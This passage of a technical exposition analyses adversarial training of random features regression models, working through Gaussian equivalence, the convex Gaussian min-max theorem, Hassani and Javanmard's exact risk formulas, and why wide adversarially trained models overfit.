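That conclusion covers M but not s. Hassani and Javanmard write that the adversarial risk depends on θ only through ‖θ‖ and ‖½Wᵀθ − β‖, but these two norms do not determine the gradient norm. For example, linear components of 0 and 2β·x both give ‖½Wᵀθ − β‖ = 1, but their gradients have lengths 0 and 2. Determining s also requires the correlation between the linear component and the signal. Adding another penalty like the second one in Hu and Lu's proof should give this correlation by the same argument, so the gap looks easy to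 fill.

### What adversarial training adds to the proof

Hu and Lu's theorem does not directly cover adversarial training of ReLU features. It assumes an odd activation function with three bounded derivatives, and ReLU is neither odd nor smooth. Hassani and Javanmard therefore use the central limit theorem of Goldt and colleagues, which does not need an odd activation function. They also include the penalty on the sum of the weights, which keeps the quadratic parts of the features from adding up.

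The loss also differs. In Hu and Lu's setting, an example's loss depends on θ only through the prediction for that example. Adversarial training adds ε‖Jθ‖, which depends on all the weights regardless of the example. Adding one example back therefore changes the weights both to fit its label better and to reduce the gradient norm.

A rough estimate shows that the second effect is small for any single example. Each example has weight 1/n in the average loss, and its feature vector has length of order √n. The gradient of its loss therefore has a part of order 1/√n from the prediction, but only a part of order 1/n from the gradient norm ‖Jθ‖. One example hardly changes this norm, and although all n together do change it, the leave-one-out problem already includes almost all of their effect.

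The proof bounds how far the minimizer moves when an example is added. Up to logarithmic factors, it moves by at most about 1/√n overall, but by only about 1/n along any direction chosen independently of that example. These bounds keep the error of the quadratic approximation small enough for the replacement argument to work.

The worst-case loss also has a kink. Expanding the square gives the term 2ε‖Jθ‖·|y − θ·r|, where r is the feature vector, and this term is not differentiable where the residual is zero. Hassani and Javanmard smooth it by replacing the product ε‖Jθ‖·|y − θ·r| with

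√(ε²‖Jθ‖²(y − θ·r)² + c)

for a small constant c. This changes the loss on each example by at most 2√c. They let c go to zero after d has gone to infinity, as they do with the strength of the penalty on the weights.

Because of this order of limits, the theorem does not establish how accurate the equivalence is at a given d. Simulations are more informative. Hu and Lu trained ridge regression on ReLU features and on the matching Gaussian features with d = 200 and n = 600. The two models had very close average training and test errors over 100 trials, even though Hu and Lu's theorem does not cover ReLU.

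### Which training problems have proofs

Mei and Montanari's exact formula had established equivalence for ridge regression without an adversary. Hu and Lu extended the equivalence to smooth, convex losses, such as the logistic loss, with a smooth regularizer that is strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere).

Bosch, Panahi and colleagues (2023), in *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization*, relaxed the requirement that the regularizer be smooth. For the squared loss and odd activation functions, they approximate a regularizer with kinks by a sequence of smooth ones. Their result covers the elastic net, which penalizes both the absolute values and the squares of the weights. It also covers the absolute-value penalty alone if the solution has few enough nonzero weights.

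In *Universality of max-margin classifiers*, Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2023) list further extensions to non-convex losses, multi-layer networks and inputs from a mixture of Gaussians. The only result on their list for adversarial training is Hassani and Javanmard's. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues prove equivalence for maximum-margin classifiers, assuming a twice-differentiable activation function σ with E[σ(G)] = E[σ″(G)] = 0. The condition on σ″ means σ has no quadratic part, which excludes ReLU, although they expect the result to hold for ReLU too.

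The adversarial theorem is narrower than most of these results. It covers the squared loss, the shifted ReLU, Gaussian inputs, a linear target and an adversary with a Euclidean budget.

### When equivalence fails

If N and n both grow in proportion to d², the model can begin to learn quadratic functions of the input, and most of the remainder no longer behaves like independent noise.

With a linear target, the quadratic part can only fit label noise. Fitting that noise would still make the model easier to attack, because a quadratic function of a Gaussian input has a mean squared gradient equal to twice its variance. The formula for s² would also change, because the ρ² terms in J² would no longer be negligible. The curves for the proportional limit therefore cannot show whether extra features help or hurt robustness at this scale.

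A quadratic target would cause a bigger problem. Suppose the model learns the component c((β·x)² − 1) for some c > 0. The gradient of this component has length 2c|β·x|, which is zero at some inputs and large at others, so a single gradient norm no longer describes the whole model. The component is also not Gaussian, so the residual may not be either. An attack along β can change the component by 2cε|β·x| + cε², and because of the second term, the model is no longer linear within the ball of radius ε. A more accurate replacement would treat β·x exactly and use Gaussian noise only for the rest.

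Strongly structured inputs can cause similar problems even when N and n are proportional to d. Suppose half of the input's variance lies along a single direction, as might happen with images that differ mainly in brightness. The position of x along this direction then affects w_ℓ·x by an amount of order 1 in almost every unit, so the remainders of different units stay correlated as d grows. The model can learn a nonlinear function of this position, and the model's gradient norm can vary from input to input. M and s would no longer be enough to calculate the adversarial risk.

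Heavy-tailed inputs affect the residual more than the gradient. Suppose x is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random positive number a. Multiplying by a does not change which ReLU units are active, so the gradient norm stays nearly the same at all inputs. But the residual is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, and its mean absolute value is less than √(2/π)·M.

For example, let a² be 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability, and suppose the size of the residual is proportional to a. The mean absolute residual is then 0.71M instead of 0.80M, so for given M and s, the Gaussian formula would overstate the damage from a weak attack by about 12%. Training would also change M and s, because inputs with a large a contribute more to the squared loss.

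Equivalence can also fail when the first layer is trained. Bosch and colleagues cite a proof that it still holds after one small gradient step. Larger changes can give many of the vectors w_ℓ a common component. If two of these vectors have an inner product of 0.5, their remainders have a correlation of about 0.22 at any d, so the remainders no longer act as independent noise.

Such training could improve or worsen robustness. A first layer aligned with β might let the model fit the signal with smaller second-layer weights, which would reduce the nonlinear part of the gradient. But the output could become steeper along the learned directions, which would help an adversary.

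## The exact formula and the curves it gives

Even with Gaussian equivalence, finding the risk still requires minimizing a loss over N weights, and that loss depends on n random examples. Hassani and Javanmard use the convex Gaussian min-max theorem to reduce this to an optimization problem in five scalars. The solution gives the limiting adversarial risk for any N/d, n/d, noise variance and attack size.

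### The convex Gaussian min-max theorem

The theorem applies to problems of the form

min over a, max over b of [b·Ga + F(a, b)].

Here G is an n × N matrix of independent standard Gaussians, and F is convex in the vector a and concave in the vector b. This is the primary problem. The theorem compares it with an auxiliary problem,

min over a, max over b of [‖a‖ g·b + ‖b‖ h·a + F(a, b)],

where g and h are vectors of n and N independent standard Gaussians. With n = 300 and N = 600, the auxiliary problem has 900 random numbers in place of 180,000. It is also much easier to solve, because its random part depends on a only through the length of a and the inner product h·a, and on b in the same way.

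*Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (2016) gives a full statement. Let Φ be the optimal value of the primary problem and φ that of the auxiliary one. For every number c,

- P(Φ < c) ≤ 2P(φ ≤ c),
- P(Φ > c) ≤ 2P(φ ≥ c).

If φ is close to some constant with high probability, then so is Φ. The first inequality comes from a result that Gordon proved in the 1980s. Only the second needs convexity. Both require a and b to range over bounded sets, so proofs add bounds that are too loose to affect the solution.

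The weights that minimize the training loss are more interesting than its optimal value. To find the length of the minimizer a, *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* solves the auxiliary problem twice, first with a unrestricted and then with its length required to differ from a candidate value α* by at least some small amount. If the restriction raises the limiting optimal value, the minimizer of the primary problem has length close to α* with probability tending to 1.

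Researchers have applied the theorem to many estimators. *Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification* (2023) lists logistic regression, phase retrieval, maximum-margin classifiers and adversarial training among the theorem's uses.

### Ordinary least squares as an example

Ordinary least squares shows how the reduction works. Suppose the labels are a linear function of N independent standard Gaussian features plus noise of variance σ², and let a be the difference between the fitted weights and the true ones. The residuals on the n training examples form the vector η − Ga, where η contains the noise. Least squares minimizes the length of this vector, which equals its largest inner product with any vector b of length at most 1:

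min over a, max over ‖b‖ ≤ 1 of b·(η − Ga).

This is a primary problem, since −G has the same distribution as G. The auxiliary problem takes three steps to solve:

1. The best b points along η + ‖a‖g, which leaves ‖η + ‖a‖g‖ + h·a.
2. For a given length α = ‖a‖, the best a points directly away from h, which makes the second term −α‖h‖.
3. In high dimension, ‖η + αg‖ is close to √n·√(σ² + α²) and ‖h‖ is close to √N.

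What remains is a function of one variable:

√n·√(σ² + α²) − √N·α.

For N < n, the function has its minimum at α² = σ²N/(n − N). The standard risk is σ² + α², which equals σ²/(1 − N/n) and diverges as N approaches n. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* obtains the same formula and notes that it was already well known. For N > n, the function becomes negative at large α. The best b is then zero, so the residuals can vanish and the model interpolates.

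### From N weights to five scalars

The features of the noisy linear model are correlated, and the label is a function of the input, not of the features. Hassani and Javanmard therefore rewrite the problem. The label and the features f are jointly Gaussian, so the label equals θ0·f plus noise that is independent of f. The vector θ0 contains the weights with the lowest standard risk, and the variance of this new noise, σ², is that lowest risk. For any other weights,

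M² = σ² + α², with α = ‖Σ^(1/2)(θ − θ0)‖,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the trained model, α² is the extra standard risk that comes from estimating the weights on limited data and from moving them away from θ0 to make the gradient smaller.

Setting a = Σ^(1/2)(θ − θ0) makes the correlated features independent, so the theorem applies. Maximizing over the direction of b works as in least squares. Minimizing over the direction of a is harder because the adversarial loss contains the product of the gradient norm and the mean absolute residual, which ties the weights to the residuals. Hassani and Javanmard separate the two by writing the loss as a maximum of linear functions of a, which introduces another vector. They can then minimize over the direction of a, leaving only its length α.

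Some vector lengths are still left in the expression. To remove them, the proof uses the identity

‖t‖ = min over τ > 0 of [τ/2 + ‖t‖²/(2τ)].

The squared length of a long random vector is nearly constant, so the proof can replace each vector length with a scalar τ. The proof also swaps the order of minimization and maximization, which needs a separate justification because the auxiliary problem is not convex-concave even when the primary problem is. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* shows that such a swap is valid in the limit.

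Bosch and colleagues explain that correlated features often make the auxiliary problem as hard as the original, because solving it generally requires solving another problem with as many unknowns as the model has parameters. They avoid this by applying the theorem repeatedly, which leaves four scalars for ordinary training with a general regularizer. They note that a squared-norm penalty is easier to handle because it is rotationally symmetric. The gradient penalty is also easier because the covariance matrix Σ is ¼WWᵀ plus a multiple of the identity, and the matrix J² in the gradient norm is approximately ¼WWᵀ plus a different multiple. The two matrices share eigenvectors, so the limit depends on W only through the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. These follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which depends only on N/d.

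### The theorem

The main theorem of Hassani and Javanmard concerns the problem

max over B, γ, τ_q, min over α, τ_g of R(α, τ_g, B, γ, τ_q),

where all five scalars are nonnegative and R is an explicit function of N/d, n/d, τ² and ε. (They write β for B, although β is also the signal vector. Their introduction also misprints the limit of N/d as that of N/n.) The theorem holds for every ε > 0 and states that the optimal values α* and τ_g*/B* are unique.

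Most of the scalars have a concrete meaning at the solution:

- α gives the standard risk, M² = α² + σ².
- τ_g/B measures how easily the prediction for a training example moves towards its label when that example joins the training set.
- γ is ε times the average worst-case residual on the training set, which is the rate at which the training loss increases with the gradient norm s.

B is the length of the vector b, and τ_q comes from the identity for vector lengths. Evaluating R also requires maximizing over one more number between 0 and 1 and solving an equation for a number ν:

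(1 + τ_g/B)·γ/(εM) = νB/τ_g + ν·erf(ν/√2) + √(2/π)·exp(−ν²/2).

The product νM is the cut-off that determines whether the model fits a training example exactly. If a model trained without the example would predict a value within νM of its label, training on the example makes the fit exact. If the prediction would be further away, training leaves a residual.

The adversarial risk of the trained model converges in probability to

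M²·(1 + 2√(2/π)·k + k²), with k = B*ν*/τ_g*.

This is the earlier formula for the adversarial risk in terms of M and s, with k = εs/M. The ratio k is how far the attack shifts each prediction, in units of the typical clean error.

For example, with τ² = 0.5, ε = 1, and six features and three examples per input dimension, the solution has σ² ≈ 0.57, α² ≈ 0.50 and k ≈ 0.55. The standard risk is 1.07, the gradient norm is 0.57, and the adversarial risk is about 2.3, compared with 1.5 for the zero predictor.

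Since R is convex in the minimizing variables and concave in the others, Hassani and Javanmard find its solution quickly with gradient descent on the five scalars. One can also set the derivatives to zero and solve the resulting equations by repeatedly substituting each estimate back into them. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* reports that this recursion converged in practice for a similar system of four equations, but does not prove that it always will.

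### The lowest standard risk that N features allow

The quantity σ² is a floor. No choice of weights gives a lower standard risk, even with unlimited training data. The theorem writes it in terms of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, but it simplifies. The excess over the label noise, e = σ² − τ², is the positive solution of

e² + (N/d − 2/π)·e − (1 − 2/π) = 0.

| N/d | Excess e |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
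| 1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.004 |

If the features were linear, d of them could represent any linear target exactly, and the excess would be zero for N/d ≥ 1. With ReLU features, the nonlinear component still adds noise. This noise averages out as features are added, because the model can represent β·x with smaller weights. For large N/d, the excess is about 0.36·d/N.

Together with the least squares formula, the floor gives the standard risk of ordinary training whenever N < n:

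M² = (τ² + e)/(1 − N/n).

At N/d = 1 and n/d = 3, with τ² = 0.5, this is 0.948/(2/3) = 1.42, which matches Mei and Montanari's formula. Adding features lowers both the numerator and the denominator. Whether the quotient rises or falls depends on both N/d, which determines the floor, and N/n, which determines the estimation error. With many examples per dimension, the floor can fall almost to τ² while N is still a small fraction of n.

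### Simulations

Hassani and Javanmard compared their formula with models they trained by gradient descent on the adversarial loss. They used d = 100, n = 300 and τ² = 0.5, drew β at random and scaled it to length 1. They then varied N for several values of ε, including 1, 2 and a value close to zero. The average risks lie very close to the theoretical curves. Each average is over 100 trials according to the figure's caption, but over 20 according to the text. The random error of each point would be about 2.2 times as large with 20 trials as with 100.

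This is good evidence for all the approximations together, since the simulated models had real ReLU features and a finite input dimension. The simulations cover only one noise level and one value of n/d. The other curves in the paper, including those for 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, are theoretical predictions.

### Where the curves start and end

Every curve of adversarial risk against N/n starts at 1 + τ², because a model with hardly any features is close to the zero predictor.

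For any ε > 0, the curve also returns to 1 + τ² at infinite width. A very wide model can fit all the training labels with a gradient norm close to zero, so its worst-case training loss can be close to zero. Since this loss is always at least ε²s²/2, the trained model's gradient norm s must also approach zero. The trained model therefore approaches the zero predictor, the only predictor with zero gradient.

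The following table compares ordinary and adversarial training for n/d = 3 and τ² = 0.5. The values are numerical solutions of the limiting equations, not readings from Hassani and Javanmard's plots.

| N/n | Standard risk, ordinary training | Adversarial risk as ε → 0 | Adversarial risk, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.5 |
| 1 | diverges | diverges | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 2.3 |
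| 5 | 0.85 | 1.14 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 2.7 |
| ∞ | 0.69 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The column for ε → 0 agrees with ordinary training for N < n and is still close at N/n = 2, but the two separate beyond that. This is surprising, because one would expect them to match throughout. Hassani and Javanmard say that they do, describing their curve for ε close to zero as Mei and Montanari's double descent curve, with its minimum at infinite width.

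Once N exceeds n, ordinary training finds the minimum-norm interpolator, whereas adversarial training, however small ε is, favors the interpolating weights with the smallest gradient norm s. Simulations with a tiny ε may not show this difference, because the pull towards a smaller s is so weak that gradient descent can take a very long time to reduce s.

Hassani and Javanmard's own plots over a wider range of N/n support this. With τ² = 0.5 and ε of 0.05 or less, their curves reach a minimum at a finite N/n and then rise.

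### Weak attacks with three examples per dimension

In the paper's most detailed set of curves, n/d is fixed at 3 and ε varies at three noise levels. Without label noise, and for ε up to 0.5, Hassani and Javanmard find that adversarial risk is lowest at a finite N/n above 1 and increases with N beyond that point. The curves for τ² = 0.5 and ε up to 0.05 have the same shape.

In these cases, adding features reduces robustness only past the optimum. The most robust model has more parameters than training examples, so the curves don't show that small models are better. In ordinary training, a wider model is always at least as good beyond the interpolation threshold, but that rule fails here.

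The floor helps explain why the optimum is on the overparameterized side. With n/d = 3, a model at the interpolation threshold has only three features per input dimension, so even the best weights have an excess standard risk of 0.14. Without label noise, this is all the standard risk that remains, so reducing it further helps a lot.

### Strong attacks with three examples per dimension

When ε is 1 or more, the adversarial risk at all three noise levels instead rises to a peak at some N/n above 1 and then falls, but it stays above 1 + τ². The peak moves to larger N/n as ε grows. Without an adversary, it is exactly at N/n = 1.

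Before the rise, the curve is flat because adversarial training returns the zero predictor. The weights stay at zero as long as any small change to them would raise the loss more through the gradient norm than it would lower it by fitting the labels better. For τ² = 0.5, the flat stretch lasts until N/n ≈ 0.52 when ε = 1 and until N/n ≈ 4.8 when ε = 2, so the harm from extra features starts at a larger N/n when the adversary in training is stronger.

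"Hurts" has a stronger meaning here than for weak attacks, because every model that learns anything has a higher adversarial risk than one that ignores its input. At ε = 1 and τ² = 0.5, the risk doubles from 1.5 to about 3.0 at N/n = 5. But past the peak, adding features reduces the risk again, so a larger model is not always less robust. The introduction to the 2022 version of the paper overstates the effect by claiming that more overparameterization generally makes robust error worse. In the abstract of the published version, Hassani and Javanmard write more accurately that high overparameterization "can hurt robust generalization".

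The late improvement in adversarial risk also has little value, because it comes from the model returning to the zero predictor. From N/n = 5 to N/n = 10, the standard risk at ε = 1 rises from 1.14 to 1.24, so the model becomes less accurate on clean inputs. The gradient norm falls from about 0.75 to 0.6, so the model also becomes less responsive to any change in those inputs.

With τ² = 0.5, an attack with ε = 1 is so strong that even the best possible random features model hardly improves on the zero predictor. Training still produces a model that does worse than the zero predictor, even though the zero predictor is always available.

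Without label noise, the predictor 0.5β·x has an adversarial risk of 0.90 at ε = 1, compared with 1 for the zero predictor. A wide enough model could closely approximate 0.5β·x, but the trained models all have risks above 1. They fail to beat the zero predictor here because they have only three training examples per dimension.

### Many examples per dimension

Extra parameters most clearly hurt robustness when the attack is weak and there is a lot of data. Hassani and Javanmard fix ε = 0.1 and plot the adversarial risk against N/n for different values of n/d. In one panel, the risk rises over the whole range of N/n for n/d = 100 and n/d = 1,000. In another panel, with a different noise level, the risk is lowest at N/n < 1 for every n/d of 10 or more.

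Here the most robust model has fewer parameters than training examples and does not interpolate, so adding more features makes it less robust. With ordinary training, extra features can instead lower the standard risk. For n/d = 100 and τ² = 0.5, the lowest standard risk below the interpolation threshold is 0.60, at N/n ≈ 0.085, while a model of infinite width reaches 0.505.

The risk cannot rise over the whole range, because every curve starts at 1 + τ² at N/n = 0 and falls at first. This fall takes up only a narrow strip at the left edge of the plot. With n/d = 100, a model at N/n = 0.1 already has ten features per input dimension, and its floor is only 0.04 above the label noise. For τ² = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the adversarial risk at this point is about 0.7, less than half of the 1.5 at either end of the curve. Adding more features from there can lower the standard risk only slightly, so almost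 any increase in the other sources of error makes the curve rise.

More data thus makes the harm easier to see when N/n is on the horizontal axis, but this does not mean that more data makes models less robust. The same N/n corresponds to 33 times as many features per input dimension at n/d = 100 as at n/d = 3. For example, a model with ten features per input dimension is at N/n = 3.3 when n/d = 3 and at N/n = 0.1 when n/d = 100.

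Under a strong attack (ε = 1), the curves keep the same general shape as the amount of data grows. For every value of n/d and τ² that Hassani and Javanmard plot, the curve rises to a peak at N/n > 1 and then falls, but not below its starting value.

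## Why adversarial training overfits when features are plentiful

A larger random features model can do everything a smaller one can, because it can give the extra features zero weight. The lowest achievable adversarial risk therefore cannot rise with N. But the trained model's risk can rise, so its weights must move further from the best ones as N grows. With unlimited data, adversarial training would find the best weights, so the harm must come from training on only n examples.

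### The best model keeps improving

For τ² = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas for M and s give a lowest achievable adversarial risk of about 0.66 with ten features per input dimension and 0.62 with ninety. But a model with ninety features per dimension, trained on three examples per dimension, has an adversarial risk of about 1.46, by the calculation below.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) study the case of unlimited data, with d fixed and n going to infinity. They look for the Pareto-optimal models, for which neither standard risk nor adversarial risk can fall without the other rising. Their adversary has one budget for the whole test distribution, so it can move some points further than others. For a linear model with squared loss, this gives an adversarial risk of (M + εs)². An adversary with a fixed radius at every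 point does slightly less damage, because it cannot concentrate its budget on the points with large residuals.

Mehrabi and colleagues study random features models on a target with a linear and a quadratic part, and plot the trade-off between standard and adversarial risk for N = 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. They find that the two risks conflict even with unlimited data. But adding features to an existing model cannot worsen the available trade-offs, because every old model remains available. The conflict between accuracy and robustness is therefore separate from the harm done by extra features.

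### Memorizing labels with a nearly flat function

We can see why adversarial training overfits from the simplified training loss, the average of ½(|y_i − f(x_i)| + εs)² over the training set. The following calculation starts from that loss and is not in Hassani and Javanmard's paper.

Suppose that N is larger than n + d. The model can then fit every training label without using the signal at all:

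1. Choose weights with Wᵀθ = 0, so that the linear component b = ½Wᵀθ is zero. This leaves N − d free dimensions.
2. Use those dimensions to fit the n labels with the nonlinear component alone. By Gaussian equivalence, this component acts like independent noise at the training inputs, so exact fits exist. The one with the smallest weights has ‖θ‖² ≈ (1 + τ²)/[μ2²((N − d)/n − 1)], where μ2² ≈ 0.091.
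3. Since the linear component is zero, the squared gradient norm is ¼‖θ‖².

This memorizing model therefore has the squared gradient norm

s0² ≈ (1 + τ²)/[0.363((N − d)/n − 1)],

where 0.363 is 4μ2², or 1 − 2/π.

The interpolating model with gradient norm s0 has a training loss of ½ε²s0², because all its residuals are zero. Any model with gradient norm s has a training loss of at least ½ε²s². The trained model minimizes this loss, so its s cannot exceed s0, whatever the value of ε. Because s² = ‖b‖² + ¼‖θ‖², the norm of its linear component b is at most s. As N/n grows, s0 goes to zero, so the linear component, which carries the signal, also shrinks to zero. This is why the risk curves return to 1 + τ² at infinite width.

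For n/d = 3, τ² = 0.5 and N/n = 30, the bound gives s ≤ 0.38, while the true signal has a gradient of length 1. The standard risk is therefore at least 0.5 + (1 − 0.38)², or about 0.88. Ordinary training at the same size gives a standard risk of 0.71, so the bound alone shows that adversarial training does worse on clean inputs here.

A nearly flat function can pass through hundreds of noisy labels because Gaussian inputs are far apart in high dimension. At d = 100, two training inputs are typically about 14 apart, while their labels differ by about 1.7, so a slope of roughly 0.12 is enough to get from one label to the other. Adversarial training requires the function to be flat within a distance ε of each training input, and with ε = 1 these balls cover very little of the space in between. A new input lies outside all of them, where the value of a memorizing function has almost no relation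 to the label.

Solving for the trained model at N/n = 30, rather than only bounding it, gives s ≈ 0.36. The model's slope along β is about 0.08, so it keeps only 8% of the signal. At ε = 0.1, its average worst-case squared error is about 0.001 on the training set and 1.46 on new inputs. The model is accurate and robust on its training data, but that robustness does not carry over to new inputs, which machine learning researchers call robust overfitting.

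These results agree with the published curves. For ε = 1, the same calculation gives an adversarial risk of 2.2 at N/n = 30, continuing the fall after the peak. The formula for s0 also explains why Hassani and Javanmard find that, under weak attacks, the risk eventually rises with N even without label noise. Removing the noise (τ² = 0) makes the labels only slightly easier to memorize, so a wide enough model still memorizes them.

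### Two ways to interpolate

Ordinary training at large width also fits every label exactly, including the noise, yet it keeps most of the signal. Without an adversary, all exact fits have zero training loss, and gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest ‖θ‖. Even a tiny ε makes training favor the exact fit with the smallest gradient norm s instead.

Whether the model keeps the signal β·x depends on how the penalty for representing it compares with the penalty for memorizing the labels. Suppose first that the penalty is the squared length of the weights. A wide model can represent β·x with a penalty of about 4d/N, because it spreads the function over many features. Memorizing all the labels takes a penalty of about n(1 + τ²)/(0.091N). Both fall in proportion to 1/N, so their ratio stays the same as the model grows. If the penalty is s² instead, it is always at least 1 for representing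 β·x, because that function has a gradient of length 1 no matter how many features produce it. The penalty for memorization still falls as 1/N, so it eventually becomes much smaller than the penalty for representing β·x.

At large N, the linear component of the minimum-norm interpolator nearly matches ridge regression on the original d inputs with a penalty of 0.363d·‖b‖² added to the sum of squared errors. For the interpolator with the smallest s, the penalty is about 0.363N·‖b‖². Standard risk is lowest when the coefficient of ‖b‖² is τ²d, which is 0.5d in this example. The minimum-norm interpolator's coefficient is close to this value at any large width, while at N/n = 30 the smallest-s interpolator's coefficient is about 65 times the best value.

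The following table compares the two training methods at N/n = 30, again with n/d = 3 and τ² = 0.5.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slope along β | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Gradient norm s | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Standard risk | 0.71 | 1.39 |
| Adversarial risk, ε = 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.46 |
| Adversarial risk, ε = 1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Under the weak attack, ordinary training gives a more robust model than adversarial training. Under the strong attack, adversarial training does better, but both do worse than the zero predictor, whose risk is 1.5.

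### Why the built-in regularization fades

Adversarial training penalizes large gradients, but this penalty weakens as the model fits the training data, so it does not prevent overfitting the way a ridge penalty does.

Suppose for simplicity that all training residuals have the same size ρ. The worst-case loss is then proportional to (ρ + εs)². For small changes to the model, minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing ρ² + λs² with

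λ = ερ/s.

Adversarial training acts like a ridge penalty whose strength λ is proportional to the residual rather than fixed, so the penalty vanishes as the fit becomes exact. A small model cannot make all its residuals small, so the penalty continues to constrain it. Once a model is large enough to fit the training data exactly, the only remaining effect of the adversary is that training selects the flattest of the exact fits.

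The loss also pushes residuals all the way to zero because its term 2εs·|r| has a kink at r = 0, much like the lasso penalty's kink at zero weight. At N/n = 30 and ε = 1, the model misses about one label in a thousand. With a weaker attack it misses even fewer, so adversarial training returns nearly the same model for every ε up to 1. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* shows the same behavior in linear models, where every training radius below a threshold gives the minimum-norm interpolator.

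Sabelli derived exact dynamics for training on a fresh example at each step, which leaves no fixed training set to memorize. For adversarial least squares with a single Gaussian class, the risk evolves, up to constant factors, as it would under ordinary least squares with an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive ridge penalty. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem. The ratio s/M governs these dynamics. M is the typical residual of a fresh example and replaces ρ in the formula for λ above. With noisy labels, M cannot fall below τ, so the penalty does not fade. The analysis does not cover random features models, but it supports the view that the overfitting comes from reusing a finite training set.

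### Interpolation and robustness in other models

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, isolate the effect of exact fitting in linear models. Their regression problem has Gaussian inputs and labels exactly equal to β·x. The adversary can move inputs only at right angles to β, so perturbations never change the true label and a perfect model would have zero adversarial risk. They compare the minimum-norm interpolator with ridge regression, both trained without an adversary. Their simulations with n = 1,000 closely match their exact limits.

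When there is no noise, the best ridge penalty in this problem is zero without an adversary and positive with one. For ε = 0.4 and d/n = 4, their formula gives an adversarial risk of 1.02 for the interpolator and about 0.96 for the best ridge estimate. The ridge penalty reduces the squared length of the model's component orthogonal to β from 0.19 to about 0.05, but increases the squared error along β from 0.56 to about 0.77. The standard risk is the sum of these two terms, so it rises from 0.75 to 0.82. The adversarial risk still falls because the adversary can exploit only the orthogonal component.

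The ridge penalty lowers the risk only modestly, and it does so partly by shrinking the estimate toward zero. At d/n = 2, the best penalty lowers the risk from 0.77 to 0.75. At d/n = 8, it lowers the risk from 1.09 to about 1.00, but the resulting estimate is close to the zero predictor, whose risk is exactly 1.

Donhauser and colleagues find the same pattern in adversarially trained logistic regression, where the adversary can shift each coordinate by up to 0.1. With eight times as many coordinates as training examples, weakening the ridge penalty keeps increasing the robust error well after the model classifies every perturbed training point correctly. Stopping gradient descent early avoids much of this increase. The model overfits just as before when the training perturbations cannot cross the true class boundary, so the overfitting is not explained by the roughly 8% of points that are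 mislabeled when perturbations can cross it. Flipping some of the training labels even lowers the robust error of the unpenalized model, because it makes an exact fit impossible, though a well-chosen ridge penalty lowers the error further.

They also trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 3, after discarding the images that were hardest to fit. Networks whose training was stopped early were more robust than those trained to convergence. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on linear models or Gaussian inputs, although telling these two digits apart is very easy.

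These experiments compare different amounts of regularization, so they show that fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness, but they don't directly show that extra parameters can. Donhauser and colleagues leave random features as an open problem because their proofs need a closed form for the worst perturbation. Hassani and Javanmard later supplied one.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a limit on the robustness of any estimator that nearly fits its training labels. They hold d fixed, let n grow and assume only that the target is smooth. If nε^d stays above a constant, so that the attack ball around a test point tends to contain training points, the worst-case adversarial risk of such an estimator cannot go to zero. With slightly larger attacks, the risk grows with n. But letting estimators fit the data more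 loosely, with the largest permitted residual growing like √(log n), does not slow their rate of convergence.

In one simulation with 80 examples and one input dimension, a local polynomial estimator had a median error of 0.072 on clean inputs and 0.158 under an attack of radius 0.05. The median error of an estimator that interpolates using a singular kernel rose from 0.093 to 0.827 under the same attack. The two were almost equally accurate on clean inputs, so ordinary test error would not have revealed that the interpolating estimator was much more vulnerable.

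Extra parameters do damage for nearly opposite reasons in Peng and Yang's interpolators and in wide random features models. Peng and Yang's interpolators have steep spikes at the training points, and the adversary moves a test input onto the nearest bad spike. In the proportional limit, the adversary cannot do this because no training input lies within ε of a typical test input. A wide, adversarially trained random features model instead has a high risk because it is too flat to follow the signal. The two results therefore do not both show that overparameterized models are too sensitive to their inputs.

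An adversarially trained model cannot fit all the perturbed inputs exactly, because the worst-case loss is positive for any model with a nonzero gradient. In this sense, Peng and Yang are right that the model in Hassani and Javanmard's work does not interpolate, and Donhauser and colleagues are right that adversarial training prevents interpolation in linear regression. But the model can still fit the original labels exactly, and with enough features it fits nearly all of them.

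### Would better regularization remove the harm?

A tuned penalty on the weights would remove part of the overfitting. A strong enough penalty returns the zero predictor, so with the best penalty strength the adversarial risk never exceeds 1 + τ². That eliminates the peak in the curves for strong attacks. One could choose the strength by measuring worst-case error on held-out examples.

For weak attacks, a well-chosen penalty can do much better than the zero predictor. With n/d = 3, τ² = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, ordinary ridge regression on random features at infinite width has an adversarial risk of 0.81 with the best penalty and 0.82 with no penalty. Unpenalized adversarial training at the same width has a risk of 1.5. A robust fit can therefore still be found from limited data when there are extra features.

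The choice of penalty matters, however. Penalizing s² more strongly would not help a very wide model, because the trained model's gradient is already too small. A penalty ζ‖θ‖² on the weights works in the right direction, since it makes memorization expensive compared with the signal. Suppose we add it to the average worst-case squared error. A wide model that still fits the labels then has roughly the linear component of ridge regression on the inputs with penalty

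0.363d + 0.363N·ε²/(ε² + 4ζ).

The second term causes the loss of the signal. It still grows with N when ζ is fixed, so a fixed penalty only delays the loss. To prevent the loss, ζ has to grow in proportion to ε²N/d. At ε = 0.1 and N/d = 90, a ζ of about 0.22 makes the second term as small as the first.

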